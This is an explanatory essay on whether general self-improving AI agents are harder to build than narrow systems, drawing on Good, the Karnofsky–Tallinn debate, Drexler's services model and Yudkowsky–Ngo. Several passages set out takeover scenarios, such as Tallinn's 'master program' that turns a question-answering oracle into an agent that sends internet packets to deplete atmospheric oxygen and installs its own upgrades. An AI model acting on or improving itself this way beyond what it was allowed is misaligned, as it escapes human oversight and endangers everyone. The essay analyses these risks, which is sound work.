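# How much harder general self-improving AI agents are to build than narrow task-specific systems

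## What is being compared, and what "harder" can mean

Most working artificial intelligence (AI) systems have been built to do one job. A chess engine plays chess and a route planner finds routes, but neither can do the other's job. Researchers have also long wanted to build a machine that can work out what to do in any domain, act on its conclusions and improve its own design. One of the older questions in the debate about AI risk is how much harder such a machine is to build than a set of single-purpose systems.

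The worry behind the question goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He added that the first one would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

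The difficulty of building general self-improving agents affects catastrophic risk because it influences which kind of system arrives first. If they are far harder to build than specialised systems, the specialised systems will transform the world first, and people will have better tools and more experience by the time general agents arrive. If they are not, a system that nobody can control might arrive early, with little warning.

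### Four features in one phrase

The phrase "general self-improving agent" combines properties that need not occur together. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), an email debate between a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and a founding engineer of Skype, concerned a machine that was "self-improving AND all-domain AND autonomous/acting". Self-improvement covers two quite different undertakings, so there are four features to distinguish.

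Breadth is the range of tasks a system can do. Independence is how much it does without a person's approval. Software self-modification means the system changes its own code, training or weights (the numbers a neural network adjusts as it learns). Hardware self-modification means it changes the chips it runs on.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates generality and autonomy on separate scales from 0 to 5. A system at level 2 for generality has mastered closely related tasks, one at level 3 can work in several domains that call for different abilities, and one at level 5 can do every cognitive task that people can. A system at level 3 for autonomy does most of the work but needs a person for critical decisions, while one at level 4 does all of the work unaided in certain circumstances. A Waymo driverless car is rated as more autonomous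 than ChatGPT-3.5, the 2022 chatbot (4 versus 2), but less general (2 versus 3).

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give an autonomy score of 3 to both AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model from the company Anthropic that could operate a web browser. Both choose long runs of actions by themselves, but they differ in efficacy, a separate scale for where those actions take effect. AlphaGo can only place stones on a simulated board (level 1), whereas Claude could reach working computer systems (level 3). An autonomy score therefore means little without knowing what the system can act on.

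Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not grade self-modification. With both kinds of it added, five familiar types of system compare like this:

| System | Breadth | Independence | Changes its own software | Changes its own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | One game | Chooses every move, but only inside the game | No; some engines learn their weights in training, under a method that people fixed | No |
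| Route planner | One task | None; it reports a route and a person drives | No | No |
| Protein-structure predictor | One kind of scientific question | None; it reports a predicted shape | No; the weights stay fixed after training | No |
| Chatbot | Very many tasks | Little; people decide what to do with the answers | No; a conversation leaves the weights as they were | No |
| Coding agent | Most of software work, and a good deal beyond it | High; it edits files and runs commands for hours within the permissions it has | In part; it can edit the code around its model and help to train a successor | No; it can help engineers to design chips |

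The route planner and the protein predictor are examples of tool AI, meaning systems that report answers or plans and leave every action to people. Tool AI need not be narrow, since a plain chatbot is a broad example. Chatbots and coding agents are not sharply separated either. The same model can power both, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that adding tools to a base model is enough to change its profile.

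### How people build each kind

A narrow system is an AI system for one task or domain. Its builders define most of the problem in advance by stating the goal, fixing the set *A* of possible answers, and supplying an evaluator, which is a test, simulator or judge that gives each answer *a* a score *s*(*a*). The system then searches *A* for the answer with the highest score. For a route planner, *A* contains the paths through a road map, and a shorter travel time earns a higher score.

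Chess adds planning, which means choosing a sequence of actions by predicting their results. The part of a system that makes these predictions is its world model. A chess engine has a perfect world model without having to learn it, because the rules specify exactly which position follows each move. The rules also specify who has won.

A protein-structure predictor takes the amino acid sequence of a protein chain and predicts the chain's three-dimensional shape. The evaluator compares the prediction with shapes that laboratories have measured. Each comparison takes a moment, although biologists needed decades of experiments to collect the measurements. Biologists can also keep back proteins whose shapes they have solved but not yet published, and use them as a held-out test, meaning one whose data and scores the system under improvement never sees.

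A general agent can pursue many kinds of goal in many domains by planning and acting. Current general agents are built around a large language model, and developers begin training that model with a goal as fixed as any in chess. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. The training algorithm, which consists of an objective and a rule for updating the weights, scores each batch of predictions automatically and then adjusts the weights to make the right continuation more likely. The model's breadth comes from the data, because predicting the next line of a contract, a proof and a bug report takes some competence at each. Pretraining a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips or more, running for weeks or months.

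The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, an evaluator scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. For mathematics and programming, the evaluator can be an answer key or a set of software tests. For advice or prose, developers rely on human ratings or on a second model that imitates those ratings.

At this point the model still only takes in text and gives out text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a harness, the code that controls the model's search, memory, tools and checks. The harness gives the model a goal and a description of the situation, runs whatever command the model writes, returns the result, and repeats the process. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a foundation model plus a harness, operating in an environment.

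Nobody has fixed *A* or *s* for everything such a system will do. A user may want a tax form and then a database repair. The agent's world model consists of the regularities its weights picked up in training and whatever it can look up. For many requests, the only evaluator is the user's opinion.

### What a system could change in itself

An agent of this kind might alter any of five layers: its harness, data, training algorithm, weights and chips. Some layers take far more resources to change than others.

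The harness is ordinary code. A coding agent can edit it in minutes, and the edit takes effect on the next run. New training data has no effect until someone trains a model on it. Changing the weights requires training, which may take hours for a small adjustment and months for a new pretraining run. To test a new training algorithm, a researcher has to train at least a small model, and an algorithm that helps a small model may not help a large one. A new chip has to be designed, manufactured and installed in a data centre before it can run a model.

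Research on self-improvement has mostly treated these layers separately. *SIA* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of work. In one, an agent rewrites the harness while the weights stay fixed. In the other, a hand-written training routine updates the weights while the harness stays fixed. The system that *SIA* introduces changes both without further human intervention, but people still supply a task description and a verifier. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) names the model, the algorithm and the data as possible targets and excludes hardware upgrades from its definition. If either approach succeeded, we would learn a good deal about self-improvement in software but nothing about improving chips.

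Self-modification is any change that a system makes to its own code, training, weights or hardware, whether or not the change is an improvement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a scale that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed in 2015. The lowest level covers programs that alter their code without necessarily performing any better, such as polymorphic viruses. The middle level covers systems that improve their performance within a fixed framework and run into diminishing returns, such as programs that search for better neural-network designs. A system at the top level improves its own ability to improve, so each gain makes it better at producing the next, in a feedback loop with no obvious limit. Recursive self-improvement in the strict sense refers to this top level.

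Liu and colleagues have a formula that makes the distinction sharper. One round of improvement is

*X*ₖ₊₁ = *I*ₖ(*X*ₖ; *Φ*ₖ)

where *X*ₖ is the part of the system under change at version *k*, *Φ*ₖ is the feedback, and *I*ₖ is the improver, the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. Suppose that *X* is a harness and that *I* remains the same program throughout. The agent may then get better at its tasks in every round, while the process that betters it stays exactly as good as it was. For recursion, the improver has to be among the things that change, and the change has to pay off in later rounds. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey from September, find that systems have managed this in limited settings. The survey finds no case yet of unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

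AI companies use the term a little differently. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, which the company said it had not achieved. A model that trained its successor unaided would meet this definition even if the successor were no better at training models and there were no compounding. A laboratory whose staff use each model to build the next one faster gets some compounding, but it does not meet the definition because people remain in charge of every step.

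### Four measures of difficulty

Like "general self-improving agent", "harder" has several meanings. It can mean that a system needs more human insight or more computing power and data, or that it is more difficult to test or to make reliable in use.

Human insight is how much people must understand before they can build a system. Good wrote that to design an ultraintelligent machine, we need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both. Pretraining has reduced that need, because developers can specify an objective for a model without a theory of law, chemistry or thought. They need more computing power and data instead. A route planner runs on a phone, whereas developing a leading general model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

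Ease of testing is how quickly, cheaply and dependably anyone can tell whether a system, or a change to it, works. It seems to strongly affect what AI can do in AI research. Anthropic reports that its Claude models match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing the goal. A well-specified experiment comes with its own test, but it may take a year to find out whether a choice of research direction was right. Choosing goals could also be hard for other reasons.

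Reliability in use is how rarely a system fails once people depend on it, on cases that nobody picked for a test. It is much harder to achieve when the system acts without supervision. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake will finish a 100-step task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Real agents catch some of their own errors, which improves the odds. A route planner with the same error rate would be merely annoying, because the driver can ignore a bad turn.

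The same piece of work can be easy by one measure and hard by another. When a coding agent rewrites a few lines of its own harness, the work takes little human insight, since the agent can draft the change itself, and the computing power needed for the draft is trivial. Testing the change can take far more. Suppose it raises the share of tasks the agent finishes from 50% to 52%. With *n* tasks for each version, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.5/*n*), so a gain of two standard errors requires 5,000 tasks per version. If each task lasts an hour, the comparison takes 10,000 hours of running time. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number needed, sometimes by a lot, but even a clear result covers only the kind of task tested, and the change may do harm elsewhere. The author of a chess engine faces much the same statistics when testing a small change, but the engine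 can play games against itself in a few seconds each, and it only has to be good at winning chess games.

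## The view that narrow systems come first and general self-improvers are much harder

Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell was evaluating the Singularity Institute when he began a debate with Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer, in 2011. The institute, a small group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worked on how to make a self-improving AI safe. Its research would matter only if such an AI arrived before something else made the research obsolete, and Karnofsky thought that very unlikely. He told Tallinn that in any given domain, including the study of intelligence itself, he expected a team of people and computers to surpass human ability before a computer did so alone.

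Karnofsky expected "a lot of useful, revolutionary narrow A.I.s" to come before general AI, but he did not predict when. Tallinn put the chance of general AI within two decades at 10% or more, and Karnofsky did not find that unreasonable. A narrow system that did only philosophy, but at a superhuman level, might quickly redo the institute's work.

### A planner that only reports

Karnofsky's model for advanced AI was a route planner, Google Maps, which displays the best route and lets the user add a constraint and ask again. In the emails, Karnofsky and Tallinn discuss a general version that Karnofsky wrote out as pseudocode. The program first turns the user's request into a utility function *U*, which gives each outcome a number according to how well it fits the request. It then goes through a list *A* of possible actions. For each action *a*, a prediction function *P* works out the likely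 outcome from a fixed body of data *D*, and *U* scores that outcome. The program keeps the action with the highest score:

*a*\* = argmax over *a* in *A* of *U*(*P*(*a*, *D*))

The last line reports *a*\* and its predicted consequences to the user. No line carries out the action, collects more data or edits the program.

Karnofsky held that only *P* had to exceed what people and computers could already do. This understates the difficulty of the rest of the sketch, because there are far too many possible plans to go through. Ten options at each of 20 steps give 10²⁰ plans. He pictured *P* as the human brain's method of prediction, worked out by researchers and run on better hardware with more data. His precedent was arithmetic, at which computers vastly surpassed people almost as soon as engineers had programmed the known procedures, without any computer having to rewrite its own code. So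 Karnofsky allowed that a very powerful general system might appear suddenly, but he denied that it would have to be independent or self-improving.

Tallinn objected that a short extra loop would turn the planner into an agent, and Karnofsky agreed that it probably would. In his view, then, independence was easy to add, and the difficulty lay in breadth and self-modification. He expected tools because he thought people would prefer to build them. Karnofsky (2012), in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, pointed out that nearly all software first calculates a best answer and then does something with it, so programmers can choose the second step. IBM's Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could equally well display its top candidates with a score for each. He suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence always involves scoring possible actions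 before taking any.

Some critics had objected to Karnofsky that a planner would need to act in order to gather data. He replied that the program can treat *D* as fixed and, if more data would help, report what to collect and why. People could let it skip particular steps of human review after those steps had worked as intended for a while. Others had argued that somebody racing for power would build an agent anyway. Karnofsky answered that such a person would already be ignoring conventional caution and would be unlikely to slow down to apply the institute's theory of safe goals. That is a reasonable point about the theory's value, but it gives no reason to think agents are hard to build. The essay's main claim is that tools are safer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, responded in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), where he renamed the proposal "non-self-modifying planning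 Oracles".

### Trial and error without a simulator

In the 2011 emails, Tallinn wondered whether it might be easier to start a cycle of self-improvement and watch than to devise a superhuman prediction method by hand. Karnofsky argued that self-improvement would be difficult to start, using chess as a comparison. A programmer who knows the rules of chess but not how to win can have a program play simulated games and learn from the results. This works because the rules provide a perfect world model. To learn general intelligence the same way, he argued, a program would need a perfect simulation of the entire real world, which seemed infeasible.

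Karnofsky then asked how the original program could tell which changes to its source code were good ones. Let *G*(*v*) be the ability of version *v* of the program, averaged over every domain. A self-improver has to estimate whether each change it considers would raise *G*. A chess programmer can estimate an engine's ability from match results, but nobody in 2011 knew how to estimate *G*, and a change that improved predictions about medicine might worsen predictions about economies. In the formula from Liu and colleagues, such a system has an improver *I* but no usable feedback *Φ*. Karnofsky concluded that its builders would probably have to understand and formalise general intelligence first. People who understood it that well could program a general system directly, without any self-modification.

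Requiring a perfect simulation is too strict, since people learn to act in the world without one, and an imperfect score can still guide improvement. Pretraining also provides a score that Karnofsky did not foresee, error in predicting text, which is easy to compute and covers a great many domains at once. This score falls short of *G* because it measures how well a model continues what people have already written, whereas a plan may have to work in a situation that nobody has written about.

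As further evidence, Karnofsky observed that the superhuman chess programs of the time, like the overwhelming majority of useful superhuman programs, owed their strength mostly to algorithms that people had written. In 2017, however, DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by learning from the rules and games against itself. This result undercuts his generalisation about how people build strong programs, but it fits his explanation, because chess is the kind of environment that a computer can simulate.

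Karnofsky also doubted that a machine could easily improve on the human method of prediction, which evolution developed by trial and error in the real world over millions of years. A machine running that method on better hardware would be cleverer than any person, but it could not repeat that process. It might therefore cure every disease and still fail to find a change to its method that it could confirm as an improvement in every domain. Skill at programming would not remove this obstacle, because he did not think writing the new code was the main challenge. When Tallinn objected that evolution had worked under severe constraints, Karnofsky partly agreed. In the end he gave substantial probability both to a machine that could improve its own method and to one that could not do so efficiently, and he called the matter a minor part of his case.

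### An improver with no need to improve

He put more weight on the order of events. He argued that a program that can write a general intelligence better than people can is probably a general intelligence already. Its owner could immediately use it to develop medical advances or, if unscrupulous, weapons, and either would be more attractive than asking it to rewrite itself and waiting. Karnofsky's 2012 essay makes the general claim that the relevant powers of self-improvement are likely to come with strong general AI or after it.

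Karnofsky argued that even an owner with rivals would not need every possible gain, because the first person to switch on such a system could feel confident of at least a week's lead, and a week would be plenty. If the owner did want improvements, the program could modify *P*, recalculate the plan, and stop as soon as the plan was fast and certain enough. In 2012 he added another stopping rule, a set number of rounds. On this account, self-improvement would not make the system independent, because the result would be a better planner that still only reported its plans.

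The argument is weaker if the ability to improve AI comes by degrees. A system far too limited to design a medicine might still find bugs in its developers' code, and in that case improvement would begin long before the system was powerful enough to make improvement unnecessary. Tallinn made a similar point about compilers, the programs that translate source code for machines, which programmers use to compile later versions of the same compilers. Karnofsky accepted the example because it described people using tools on the way to general AI, which he also expected. He doubted only that a computer less intelligent than people could modify its own code, without their help, until it was more intelligent than they were.

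That is a much narrower claim than "self-improvement is very hard", and it does not settle how fast a team of people and tools might progress. Karnofsky said little of the disagreement was technical and traced most of it to philosophy and to guesses about how people would use AI. At the end of the exchange, he thought the most likely outcome was that narrow AI would overtake the institute's work. He also saw a very strong possibility that the whole framework was wrong and that the debate would look silly in 50 years.

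### Improvement spread over many systems

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, gave the view its fullest form in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He asked what people would use an advanced AI for, instead of what it would be like. He described AI in terms of services, which are tasks that a system performs for a client, either a person or another program. A translation service takes in a text and outputs a translation, which completes the task. Deep knowledge of history or chemistry may improve the translation, but it gives the system no reason to make plans about the world.

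Drexler expects the range of AI services to grow until it covers practically every task people want done, a condition he calls comprehensive AI services. One of these services is developing new services, which includes interpreting a client's request, suggesting designs, building and testing a system, and upgrading it after use. This service lets the collection as a whole acquire abilities it lacks. Drexler regards such an open-ended capacity as general intelligence, which no single service needs to have.

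Drexler argued that a collection of narrow systems can improve itself recursively, because advances in AI will let people automate all human tasks bit by bit, including the parts of AI research that people still do by hand. By 2017 researchers had used automated search to find network designs, training settings and update rules for learning. People had to define the space for each search, and Drexler thought that this would depend on human insight for some time. Even so, he saw no obvious limit to how much progress each unit of human effort might eventually yield. He warned that accidents, abuse and economic disruption could come sooner than people expected, so building narrow systems first does not guarantee a slow transition.

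He argues that an agent that transforms itself would be "strictly more difficult to implement" than automated research. It would need all the same abilities, such as developing training algorithms, making benchmarks and designing chips, and would also have to combine them in one tightly integrated system that works without people and acts in the world. Self-improvement sounds simpler but isn't, he argues, because "drawing a conceptual boundary around a system does not simplify its contents".

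This comparison of what the two kinds of system must be able to do is hard to fault, but it is weaker evidence about how much work each takes to build. If one training process produced many of the abilities together, a single broad model might take less work than a hundred separate services. Drexler thought it would be surprising if any one network architecture were best for choosing Go moves, identifying faces and translating English into French. He finished the text in 2018, when separate systems did these tasks.

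Computing power plays little part in his argument. He estimated that a machine performing about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which cost $150,000 in 2017, might already exceed the basic functional capacity of a human brain. He sees the difficulties as integration and dependability. On dependability, he argues that developers usually separate an AI's learning from its work, unlike people, who learn by doing. They release a fixed version, collect data from all the copies in use, train an upgrade centrally and test it before sending it out. A fleet of self-driving cars can provide millions of miles of experience a day. A car that rewrote its own software would have only its own miles to learn from, and nobody could test it in advance because it would keep changing.

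The blogger Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), explains the idea with an analogy to machines. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body, whereas people built the car, the crane and the gun separately and did better at each. Alexander also writes that human researchers would still have to put the services' discoveries together, and that full automation of AI research would be nobody's first choice. Drexler himself goes further, expecting basic research to need very little human intervention and people's part in development to shift towards describing tasks and judging results.

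Drexler gives a reason, similar to Karnofsky's, why developers who could build a self-improving agent would hold back. In the usual stories of runaway AI, a system becomes good at improving AI before it becomes good at seizing power. Its developers, who would have practical experience with weaker predecessors, could first use it to speed up their ordinary research. By the time a self-transforming agent was feasible, they would already have services that did whatever they might have wanted the agent for. He adds that developers who optimise these components for a task strip out everything the task does not need, which would leave the components no spare capacity for planning to take over the world.

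He concedes that better services make self-transforming agents easier to build, that there is "no bright line" between the two, and that somebody will probably build such agents unless others actively prevent it. But he expects that the world will already have very capable services to defend itself with by then.

Another difficulty is that many problems do not fall within any one specialty. Alexander's example is planning a defence against nuclear attack, where there are few past cases to train on and people rely on common sense drawn from thousands of domains. Drexler pictures services as tiles that cover a space of possible tasks. A program could represent each task and each service as a vector, then send the task to the service with the highest cosine similarity. Software could already find 100 near neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds. A task that no existing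 service covered would go to a slower service that trains a new system for it, and if necessary to one that does more general AI research.

For problems like Alexander's, Drexler allows that a service may itself need a broad model of the world and the ability to reason across domains. He thus defends his model by widening it to include systems that are no longer narrow. Drexler himself says that "comprehensive" in his phrase is effectively equivalent to "general" in artificial general intelligence. His view is still distinctive because he claims that nobody needs to combine breadth, independence and self-modification in one system.

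### A wing in a simulator and a wing in the air

Commenters on LessWrong, a web forum where much of this debate took place, connected the problem of scoring to the problem of acting in the world. One gave the example of a program that improves an aircraft wing by trying an enormous number of shapes in a fluid simulator and keeping the one that performs best. The commenter argued that people see this work and, confusing the simulation with reality, imagine a stronger program of the same sort that optimises real wings or anything else in the real world.

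In the simulator, a shape *x* is a list of numbers and its performance *S*(*x*) is another number. Both exist inside the computer, and the program can evaluate *S* as often as needed. The performance of a real wing, *R*(*x*), depends on air and metal. To optimise *R*, a system can either build and test wings in vast numbers, much as evolution tests animals, or form a model of the world, search inside the model, and build what it finds. The second option requires a link between symbols and things, so that "lift" in the model stands for the force on an actual wing. Philosophers call the problem of making this link the symbol grounding problem.

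Suppose a simulated run takes one second, and building and testing a real wing takes a week. A million trials then take less than 12 days in the simulator and about 19,000 years in the workshop. A system that acts in the world therefore has to rely on its model, which will be wrong in places. If the model's prediction for a shape *x* is *M*(*x*) = *R*(*x*) + *e*(*x*), where *R* is the real performance and *e* is the error, then a search for the highest *M* tends to favour shapes with large positive errors, and a wider search can find more of these shapes.

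On the commenter's account, the wing program works only on the simulation and never on the environment. Aircraft makers get real wings from it because engineers decide what the variables stand for, check the simulator against measurements and build the wing. A general agent would have to do all this itself for any goal it was given. The commenter thought it enormously difficult to define goals in the outside world for a system that builds its own world model. That is understandable, because the person who writes the goal does not know in advance what the model will contain.

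Another participant objected that the word "optimiser" need not imply blind search through huge numbers of trials. The commenter was willing to discuss systems that work from a model of the world, and did not call them impossible, but argued that they involve several kinds of work that the wing program never has to do. Success with simulated wings is therefore poor evidence, on this view, that such systems are close.

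### The argument in steps

Karnofsky, Drexler and the commenter wrote for different purposes, and none of them states the whole case. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. Trial and error finds good designs quickly when each trial is cheap and the score is accurate.
2. In many single domains, people can supply such a score from rules, a simulator or measurements.
3. **No score that is both cheap and accurate covers every domain at once.**
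4. A system therefore cannot reach general ability by trying out changes to itself, unless somebody already understands general intelligence well enough to judge the changes.
5. Meanwhile, people can combine systems built for separate tasks, including the tasks of AI research, and get most of what they would want from a general self-improver.
6. Putting breadth, independence and self-modification into one system adds work and danger, and little that people would pay for.
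7. So narrow systems will transform the world before a general self-improver arrives.

The argument depends most on step 3. Karnofsky's question about source code and the commenter's wing are both instances of it. Drexler relies on it less explicitly when he expects developers to add abilities service by service because no single design will be best at everything. If one easily obtained score could teach a system many domains at once, breadth would no longer be the hard part, and a general system might arrive before most of the narrow ones.

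Steps 5 and 6 could still hold in that case. Drexler could accept a very broad model as one more service and still see no reason to let it act alone or rewrite itself. His case would then depend on whether companies and governments are content with systems that wait for instructions, which has little to do with what is hard to build.

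## The view that general ability is unavoidable and self-improvement is a short cut

Jaan Tallinn expected a self-improving system to take less work than the planner Karnofsky had in mind, because the team would need less insight of its own. A team writing a superhuman planner from scratch has to understand everything that goes into it, whereas a team with a mediocre early version of a self-improving system can use it to help build the next one. Later writers gave other reasons to doubt that anyone can build a powerful general planner and nothing more.

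### Early versions as builders

Karnofsky and Tallinn pictured AI projects differently. Karnofsky's planner starts from a prediction method that researchers have already worked out. Tallinn, who had programmed for most of his life, imagined a long series of revisions, as in any large software project. Software teams are always looking for programmers, so he found it plausible that they would use a half-finished AI as one. He thought it might be good at the work precisely because it was not human, as machines and people made strong teams mainly because they were different.

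His comparison with compilers supports less than it seems to. A compiler that compiles its own source code may produce a faster copy of itself, but compiling the same source with that faster copy just produces the same program again. Any further gain requires somebody to write better source code. So a program can help build itself without contributing any of the new ideas.

Tallinn thought the new ideas would come. Karnofsky had doubted that a machine could easily improve on the human method of prediction, given evolution's head start. Tallinn replied that human cognition is a very recent product of evolution and probably far from the best possible. It evolved from unsuitable materials, in a body with many other jobs to do. Evolution also selected for the survival of genes, not for clear thinking, which is why people have so many cognitive biases. A mind of another kind, able to follow extremely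 long chains of inference, would probably notice easy improvements that people had missed. These are good reasons to believe that better designs exist, but they do not explain how a system would recognise one.

For a system that only answers questions, which he called an oracle, Tallinn distinguished three scenarios:

1. The oracle cannot predict what changes to its own code and hardware would do. Tallinn held that it is then not really more powerful than its creators.
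2. The oracle can predict the effects better than its developers can, and makes the changes. This is the classic case of recursive self-improvement.
3. The oracle could find improvements but does not make them, because it has no drive to or because some safeguard prevents it.

He considered the third scenario unstable because anyone could connect the oracle to a "trivial 'master' program" with a measurable goal. The program would repeatedly query the oracle for the best next action and carry it out. In his example, it queries the oracle about which packets of data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. If the program requests improvements to the oracle's code and installs them, the third scenario turns into the second.

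Such a loop takes very little insight to write, but it doesn't improve reliability. Each pass is another chance to act on a wrong prediction with nobody there to notice. Karnofsky also pointed out that a program that can only send packets may accomplish less than a well-funded person with a body.

The first scenario is the weakest of the three. A chess engine can beat the people who wrote it without having any model of its own code, so a system can surpass its makers at something without being able to predict changes to itself. Tallinn answered that a planner with this gap would in fact be a narrow system. It could not predict what individual people would do in domains where they were better than it was, and rivals could attack its owners through those domains. He also doubted that predicting a world full of intelligent agents was any easier than programming, since he knew many people, himself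 included, who were good at programming and bad at prediction. Karnofsky replied that it may be impossible for anyone to predict individuals precisely, since people are much cleverer than insects but still cannot predict exactly what a given insect will do.

Near the end of the exchange, Tallinn said he understood Karnofsky to be at least 99% confident that three conditions would all hold: the first general AI would be a planner, it would have no side effects, and nobody would use it to create another kind of AI. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his position. If the three conditions are independent and each has a probability of 90%, the probability that all of them hold is only 73%. Tallinn put it at less than 10%. The same arithmetic can be applied to a machine that has to be all-domain, self-improving and independent, but it lowers the probability much less if those three properties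 tend to arrive together, as Yudkowsky argued they largely do.

### The hard parts that tools and agents share

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky identified four components in Karnofsky's pseudocode that he called magical, meaning only that nobody had explained how they worked. The components are for understanding what the user wants, modeling the world, finding a good plan without trying every possible one, and explaining that plan to the user. An agent also needs the first three, so Yudkowsky expected tools and agents to look much more alike inside than outside. Explaining the plan is, if anything, extra work that an agent could often skip. He thought a superhuman planner that never improved itself was unlikely but not impossible, and that ruling out self-modification would remove "only one dimension of the work".

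The planning component shows how far a route planner is from a general one. A standard method for finding routes, called A\* search, gives each junction *n* a score

*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *w* · *h*(*n*)

where *g* is the travel time from the start to *n*, *h* is an estimate of the time remaining that is never too high, and *w* is a weight. The program explores the junctions with the lowest scores first. With *w* = 1 it finds the fastest route. With *w* = 1.2 it usually explores fewer junctions, and the route it finds is at most 20% slower than the best one. All this depends on having a decent *h*, which for roads can be the straight-line distance divided by the top speed. Nobody has anything like a straight-line distance to a cure for a disease. A general planner would therefore return a plan that was good at best, and which plan it returned would depend on what its search happened to find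 easy to invent, as well as on the user's goal.

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a later discussion, also locates the danger in this search, because it is hard to specify a search for powerful plans that excludes the catastrophic ones. The problem is the same whether the program carries out the plan it selects or only prints it.

Yudkowsky also rejected the idea of running the human method of prediction on faster hardware. Nobody solves a Rubik's Cube in close to the fewest possible moves by ordinary human planning. Researchers did it by spending years on mathematics and writing programs that used a better method than their own brains do. A planner that beats humanity at such problems must therefore be able to do original computer science and write code. Yudkowsky noted that people do all this without modifying themselves, so by this argument the planner would need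 most of the skills for self-modification but would not have to modify itself. The argument doesn't provide a way to evaluate such modifications. Anyone can count the moves in a solution to the cube, but Karnofsky complained that nobody had a comparable way to score a change to general intelligence.

The explaining component may also fail to give an explanation that people can follow or check. A full account of why the chess computer Deep Blue chose a move would be a tree of billions of positions. A planner might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and Yudkowsky observed that people could not even check that the protein would fold as promised. Narrow protein-structure predictors can now do a good part of that check, which is the kind of help Karnofsky expected from narrow systems. Yudkowsky worried more generally that users would respond by adding clarity or accuracy to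 the planner's goal, and that this would produce new failures. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The planner reports that death is certain, and the patient commits suicide, which makes the prediction come true at no cost.

Some readers objected that Google Maps, the example that started the argument, works well without doing research or writing code. They were right, and this limits Yudkowsky's argument to planners that outdo humanity at hard problems in any domain. A wide range of systems below that level can still be useful. Automated theorem provers, for instance, had already found proofs that people had not, without doing anything that resembled human research.

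On this view, Google Maps is poor evidence about the general planner Karnofsky wanted. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who starts with a route planner and extends it to more and more kinds of planning is "doomed", and that experienced people in the field know it. An ordinary programmer writes a program to fit a problem, whereas an AI researcher has to work out how a program could fit itself to problems. Another commenter argued that Google Maps can explain a route because its programmers decided in advance that a line on a map was the right kind of explanation, but a general planner would have to work out what kind each question needs.

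Google Maps has since acquired some of the abilities of an agent. Daniel (2026) announced in *Ask Maps gets more helpful with food ordering and more* that Maps could find a restaurant along the user's route and put a dish in the user's cart. As Yudkowsky would have predicted, Google did this by connecting Maps to Gemini, its general language model, rather than by extending the route planner. But the user still reviews and completes the order, as Karnofsky would have predicted.

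### Red cars and blue cars

In a long written conversation with Ngo in September 2021, Yudkowsky explained why he expected AI systems to become general even if nobody aimed for that. He argued that a system trained to drive red cars will also be able to drive blue cars, because the two tasks have nearly everything in common. Developers can try to make it refuse to drive blue cars, but they cannot keep it from having the ability. He believed that many tasks that look unrelated also have much in common. For example, people have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", so they design cars with abilities that evolved for other purposes.

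As evidence, Yudkowsky pointed to GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Years earlier, the economist Robin Hanson had argued against him that AI would need separate training for many specific domains. Yudkowsky observed that GPT-3 had a simpler architecture and generalised more widely than he had expected, which put reality even further from Hanson's view than his own position had been. GPT-3 got this breadth from pretraining alone, which weakens the main premise of the narrow-first argument, that no score covering every domain is both accurate and easy to compute.

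Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, accepted GPT-3 as evidence against Hanson but also used it against Yudkowsky. GPT-3 could do a range of reasoning tasks but was hardly an agent. Systems that learn mainly by predicting the world may lack much of the machinery that people use to pursue goals, so Ngo thought it plausible that AI could come to understand the world much better than people do while being less inclined to act on it. Evolution shaped people to survive and compete but did very little to make them good at science, so an AI with Einstein's scientific ability might be much easier to build than one with a comparable ability to take over the world. Yudkowsky broadly agreed but thought Ngo underestimated how much the two abilities share. He admitted that he had never had much luck explaining what they share, which makes this part of his case hard to assess.

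Yudkowsky described GPT-3 as a vast collection of shallow patterns and suspected that adding more layers to such a network would not by itself produce a true general AI. Developers have since added reinforcement learning on tasks to the training of these networks, so nobody has run a clean test of that suspicion. He also conceded that a system might prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach by memorising huge numbers of shallow patterns and searching deeply, without ever understanding mathematics as abstractly as people do. He was not sure that this would work, but his theory did not rule it out. A computer can check a formal proof with certainty and little computation, so proponents of the narrow-first view would expect specialised systems to do well at theorem proving.

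### Why agents might earn more and learn more

Karnofsky had argued that nearly all software makes suggestions and leaves people to act on them. Yudkowsky found many counterexamples, such as computers that reallocate memory and cars that change the fuel mix without the user's approval. He argued that people notice the programs that require their input and overlook the rest.

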